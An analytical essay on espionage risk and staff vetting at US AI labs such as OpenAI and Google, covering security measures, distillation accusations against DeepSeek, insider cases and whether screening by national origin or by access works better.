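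Some people also found OpenAI's complaints about copying hypocritical. The New York Times and other publishers have sued it for training on their articles without permission, and Lehane asked the White House to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI says such training is fair use because its models turn the material into something new. DeepSeek could make a similar argument about training on OpenAI's answers, though it would still have to address OpenAI's terms of service.

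Lehane did not mention distillation, even though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of it six weeks earlier. In an October 2025 submission to the same White House office, OpenAI (2025) listed talent among the national resources on which America's lead depends, along with chips, data and energy.

### The security overhaul

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security against corporate espionage. The most distinctive measure was information tenting, which allows only approved staff to know about or discuss a project. While OpenAI was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space.

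| Measure | What it does | Routes it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Limits who knows about a project | Employee theft, state-directed espionage |
| Fingerprint scans | Limit who can enter certain rooms | Employee theft, state-directed espionage |
| Offline systems | Keep key technology off the internet | Mainly hacking |
| Internet access only with approval | Blocks unapproved outside connections | Hacking, and staff uploading files |
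| Tighter vetting | Looks for staff who might misuse access | Employee theft, state-directed espionage |

The rule on internet access might have stopped uploads like Ding's.

The report relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, so it is unclear how strictly the company applied the rules or what the tighter vetting involved. According to the report, DeepSeek sped up security work that was already under way, and the dates support this. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, so the tenting around o1 cannot have been a reaction to R1. OpenAI had also put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024, and was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" in early 2024, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on AI companies' efforts to catch moles.

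In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and its offices now have turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). That piece summarizes a Financial Times investigation that again relied partly on an unnamed source.

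OpenAI made nine counterintelligence hires in 2025 and 22 in 2026, as of mid-November. These figures come from the workforce data company Revelio Labs and were reported by Reuters, which is cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic's hires rose from 14 to 33 over the same period. OpenAI was also advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, on a salary of up to $500,000. The 2024 job had asked for three years' experience, according to Huxiu. The new investigator would look for threats from outside attackers and suppliers as well as employees.

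It is hard to tell how much of this is a response to China. Saudi Arabia, Russia and commercial competitors also want AI secrets, and the hiring figures are not broken down by threat.

OpenAI's older weaknesses were more basic. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, five people familiar with the company said that staff had warned its leaders about poor security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code, including a potential spy, could see details of many projects, even sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

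OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. But in August 2026, according to one of the sources, an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto improving its security infrastructure, which suggests that the company thought its security still needed work.

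### Does any of this justify watching staff more closely?

CNAS points out that distillation gets around the insider threat programmes American companies have invested in to protect their weights, because it does not need the weights. If everything OpenAI has alleged about DeepSeek is true, the culprits were customers using disguised accounts rather than insiders. The right defences against distillation are better checks on who is using the API, limits on suspicious bulk requests, and cooperation with cloud companies and resellers.

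R1 is only weakly connected to insider risk. It showed that a Chinese company had the skill to catch up quickly with a new kind of model, and such a company could make good use of a leaked research idea. That is a reason for OpenAI to limit who knows about unreleased work, but it doesn't help identify which employees might leak.

OpenAI has other grounds for tightening security. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum and stole details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI did not inform law enforcement or promptly make the breach public, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to a New York Times report that Lu summarises. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, to complain to the board that the company was doing too little to keep Chinese spies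 out. Lu sensibly concludes that if a lone hacker could get in, a state probably could too. But the hacker broke in from outside, and nobody has shown that China or an employee was involved.

China is a more likely culprit in a 2024 phishing attempt. A hacking group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter, and suspects is based in China, sent OpenAI employees emails carrying malware. OpenAI said its defences had kept the messages out of company inboxes. Mahmood, who calls the group "Diplomatic Specter", rightly cites the attempt as evidence that Chinese hackers are targeting American AI developers. Because the employees were the intended victims, email filters and training would help them more than background checks.

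The best argument for watching insiders is their access. Mahmood observes that many engineers, researchers and support staff need trade secrets to do their jobs, which makes those secrets hard to protect. Ding's thefts show that the danger is real. Mahmood also says that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts, but that claim conflicts with the judge's later reasons for acquitting Ding of economic espionage.

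As of early December 2026, no OpenAI employee is publicly known to have been charged with passing secrets to China. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October for allegedly bugging an executive conference room, but the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) identifies him as a Saudi national, and prosecutors have alleged that he had contacts with a Saudi royal. The lack of charges is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked to China, since Google needed an outside tip to discover most of what Ding had taken.

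## Does staff vetting single out employees of Chinese origin?

Little is publicly known about how Google and OpenAI vet their staff. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that both had tightened their screening of employees and job candidates because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to get company secrets. Its sources were unnamed people who worked directly with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The newspaper also noted concern about growing xenophobia in an industry that employs many people of Asian ancestry.

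Neither Google nor OpenAI has published its criteria for vetting staff. Saxena, who summarised the report for Asia Financial, describes a screening system from Strider Technologies, though it is unclear whether either company uses it. The system collects data on how foreign agents target companies, for instance through Chinese "talent plans" that recruit scientists with high pay, and uses AI to flag people for a closer look. One security analyst told the newspaper that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" makes a person vulnerable to exploitation, even if they mean no harm. Applying that standard literally would flag almost everyone with parents in China.

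None of this shows that either company discriminates. The reports name nobody whom Google or OpenAI turned down or kept off a project for being Chinese, but rejected candidates seldom learn the reason, so such cases could have gone unreported. There is much more evidence of a hostile climate around the companies and of pressure on them to be stricter.

### The case that the companies are too lax

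Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about Chinese espionage in his 2023 memo to the board. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason and disputes his description of its security. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he accused the leading labs of handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter" and called for intense vetting and surveillance of researchers. Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI fired him, and knowing the reason would tell them little about the company's staff.

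The Washington Examiner's *This university wants to use AI to boost China’s military* (2024) used LinkedIn profiles to identify 26 OpenAI employees with links to Tsinghua University in Beijing, which does defence research for the Chinese government. At least four had researched AI there, and one had interned at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. OpenAI replied that it recruits "world class talent", works with third parties to identify threats during hiring, and has internal systems to guard against malicious insiders.

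The count is probably too low because some profiles were private. But it comes with no evidence that any of the 26 did anything wrong. Tsinghua is one of China's best engineering universities, so any company that hires the world's best AI researchers will hire some of its graduates.

On April 29, 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, to ask how many PRC nationals each company employs, how many of them can access model weights, and which roles PRC nationals may not hold. The senators also asked about vetting and what the companies would tell the government after a theft. Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) includes the text of their request.

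That last question is hard to answer publicly. Listing closed roles would give evidence to anyone who sued the company for national-origin discrimination, unless an export rule required the restriction, and answering "none" would make the company look careless. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* noted that the senators also asked what help the companies wanted from Congress. Replies were due in May, and neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published one.

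The senators relied partly on Ding's case, which the judge had not yet acquitted him of espionage in, and partly on an "April 2025 report" that they did not name. Their description matches *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study that Harris and Harris (2025) wrote at their company, Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. They also say that China's Ministry of State Security pressures ethnic Chinese, including some US citizens, through their relatives and property in China.

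Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year for their report, and War on the Rocks (2025) praised their "extraordinary inside access". TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* called the report hawkish in tone. The report's evidence on staff comes largely from anonymous interviews, and it names no AI researcher coerced by China. Its most vivid story is about students and reached print at third hand. A power cut at Berkeley stopped Chinese students from making a compulsory check-in, and they panicked about what might happen to their families. A dormitory assistant told counterintelligence staff, and a former official later told Harris and Harris.

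Another former official told Harris and Harris that unpublished Google research had reached China and circulated among university students there. That would be serious if true, but it doesn't show whether an insider or a hacker took the research. Harris and Harris also claim that China gives priority to ethnicity, though they concede in a footnote that public sources tend to emphasise nationality. Their claim relies on several unnamed former officers, which is weak evidence for suspecting American citizens.

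Coercion does happen, though. Boing Boing's *FBI to Silicon Valley firms* (2021) relays FBI agent Nick Shenkin's account of Chinese agents threatening to deny dialysis to an employee's mother in China. How often this happens at AI companies is unknown.

The most specific allegation of lax security in the Gladstone report concerns two flaws in OpenAI's systems, not the nationality of its staff. A former OpenAI researcher said that one flaw could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and that the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. If he was right, OpenAI needed to repair its systems, and singling out Chinese employees would not have fixed either flaw.

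### The case that suspicion falls on origin

In January 2025 the writer Jasmine Sun reported for Business Insider on the mood among Chinese tech workers. After one woman, Sarah, talked to a man at an AI event in San Francisco, he posted about her on X. The post drew millions of views, other people speculated that she was a Chinese spy, and she stopped going to networking events.

In *spy mania*, published in her newsletter jasmi.news, Sun accepts that Silicon Valley probably has some Chinese spies but objects to using nationality to find them, calling it "an extremely blunt tool". She writes that some AI labs have whole teams in which nobody has a US passport, and that talented Chinese people are already turning down AI jobs because of suspicion and visa trouble. She gives no figures, and her examples involve strangers at parties and visa delays, so they are evidence about the general climate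 rather than how Google or OpenAI vet staff.

Civil rights groups mostly argue from the government's record. Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*, spoke to the House committee on China for the advocacy group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC. He agreed that Chinese economic espionage is a serious threat, but argued that investigators who cannot tell a scientist with family in China from a Chinese agent will waste their effort on the scientist.

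One of his cases shows the risk of encouraging staff to report suspicious colleagues. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, sent public information to a former classmate in China and put him in touch with a colleague, who reported her. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 and later dropped the case. The Commerce Department moved to fire her anyway, and in 2018 a federal board ruled that she should get her job back. A company with a neutral policy can still investigate mainly Chinese staff if those are the people their colleagues report.

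Driving people out can also harm security. Committee of 100's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) describes the case of Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist whom officials accused of communist sympathies and spying but never charged. He returned to China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

A milder example from AI is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google in 2025. Metz and Tan's New York Times article, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reports that he wrote in a blog post that he had moved partly because Anthropic's executives publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he wrote. This is his own account, and it concerns public statements rather than vetting.

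American labs would struggle to replace their employees of Chinese origin. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it announced were born in China. Metz and Tan cite a study of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still do. Matt Sheehan, who helped write the study, argues that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. These figures support his point about the benefits but don't measure the risk.

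Metz and Tan say that fears of theft by Chinese nationals "are not unfounded" and cite the 2023 breach at OpenAI as an example. An outside hacker carried out that breach, but as with Aschenbrenner's memo, it has become a reason to worry about Chinese employees.

### The June order and the October arrest

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to exclude staff by nationality, cutting its foreign employees off from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for more than two weeks. As a measure against Chinese espionage, the restriction was too broad because it applied to British engineers as well as Chinese ones, and too narrow because it did not apply to naturalised Americans, even if they had close ties to Beijing.

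According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, administration officials had already suggested keeping foreign staff at all US labs away from the best models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model at about the same time, after talks with officials. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* describes that as a limit on public access, which is different from a ban on foreign researchers.

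OpenAI's most serious known insider case has no reported link to China. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The Department of Justice charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has not been charged with trade secret theft or economic espionage, although prosecutors have said he could face more serious charges.

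According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder around September 30 in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project, and that he intended to stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI fired him and referred the case to the FBI.

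Alfozan joined OpenAI about a year after the Financial Times first reported on the company's tighter vetting. If the allegations are true, that vetting failed to catch him, and a programme focused on Chinese staff would have been even less likely to do so.

A Chinese engineer can also be accused of stealing for an American company. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he took the entire codebase of its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley’s AI Race* (2025) reports that he sold about $7 million of xAI stock after accepting the offer. On September 2 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. The temporary order does not prove xAI's claims. Even if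 they are all true, the case is about competition between two California companies, and Li's origin would be the only reason to count it as Chinese espionage.

### Screening by origin and screening by access

An invented example shows how much the results of vetting depend on whom a company checks. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff. Of these, 900 were born in China, 60 have access to the model weights, and 18 belong to both groups. One of the 60 plans to steal the weights. The company's vetting always identifies the thief but wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people.

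| Group the company checks | People | Chance of finding the thief if origin makes no difference | Chance if PRC-born staff are five times as likely to steal | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All PRC-born staff | 900 | 30% | 68% | About 45 |
| Everyone with access to weights | 60 | 100% | 100% | About 3 |
| PRC-born staff with access | 18 | 30% | 68% | About 1 |

Of the 60 employees who could have taken the weights, 18 were born in the PRC. If origin makes no difference, there is a 30% chance that the thief is one of those 18. Checking all 900 PRC-born employees will therefore usually miss the thief, and 882 of them could not have taken the weights.

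Now suppose that pressure from the Chinese state makes a PRC-born employee five times as likely to steal as a colleague with the same access. The 18 PRC-born employees then have a combined weight of 90, against 42 for everyone else, so the chance that the thief is PRC-born is 90 in 132, or 68 percent. Origin is now useful information, because a company that could run only 18 checks would do much better to check the PRC-born staff with access than to pick 18 of the 60 at random.

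But checking only the 18 would still miss the thief about a third of the time, and checking the other 42 people costs little compared with the value of the weights. Each of the 18 would still have a 96 percent chance of being innocent. The figure of five is made up, and nobody has published a measured one.

Screening by access has less of an advantage when the secret is an idea. Harris and Harris's interviewees believe that experts can pass on some valuable algorithmic insights in a ten-minute conversation. If all 3,000 employees know the insight, any of them might leak it, and origin makes no difference, the 60 with access to weights include the thief only 2 percent of the time. Checking the 900 works better in this case, but it still puts about 45 innocent people under suspicion to find at most one thief. The company would do better to let fewer people know the idea, as OpenAI does with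 information tenting, and then check those people.

China's recruiters also seem to care about access. Tromblay quotes the application guide for a Chinese recruitment plan, which seeks people in "senior positions in internationally renowned companies and institutions". According to Just Security, Beijing has also pursued leading researchers with no ties to China.

### Vetting by access and foreign contacts

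In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose a system that would put much of this into practice. They borrow from the plans that defence and chip companies use to control foreign employees' access to restricted technology, and match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do:

- Most staff would go through only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking abilities, would also face a review of their foreign contacts, including regular travel and business ties.
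- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

Vetting staff based on their access is much better than vetting them based on nationality, because it leaves most Chinese employees alone and subjects an American with access to the model weights to the same scrutiny as a Chinese colleague. Even Harris and Harris, despite their alarm, want to vet and clear foreign researchers rather than exclude them.

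The contacts test would still affect employees of Chinese origin more than others. Khawam and Schnabel take it from a military export rule that covers regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. An engineer who visits her parents in Nanjing every spring could meet both criteria, while a colleague from Ohio with large gambling debts would meet neither. The top tier also covers financial vulnerability, which helps, but the middle tier should too. Reviewers would also need to ask whether a contact gives anyone real leverage over the employee.

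Rating people by their official access would also have understated the risk from Alfozan, who allegedly wanted to know what executives said in a room he had no right to enter. Locks and cameras therefore have to cover people in low tiers too.

For some roles, nationality would matter whatever the company preferred. Khawam and Schnabel expect labs to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related tests, because the government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technology.

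They also see an obstacle in California's background-check law, which lets candidates request a copy of an outside investigator's report. They suggest a narrow exemption from Congress, and also that the federal government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keeping the intelligence to itself and sending the company only a recommendation about a person's access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already offers AI companies help with such vetting.

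That would protect sources, but an engineer would have no way to find out that an official had misread a family visit or confused two people with the same name. After the China Initiative, Chinese-origin staff have good reason to want more than a promise of fairness. Khawam and Schnabel do not propose an appeal, but an independent reviewer cleared to see the file could hear one without showing the file to the candidate. If the strictest vetting covers only a few dozen people at each company, the reviewer would have few cases.
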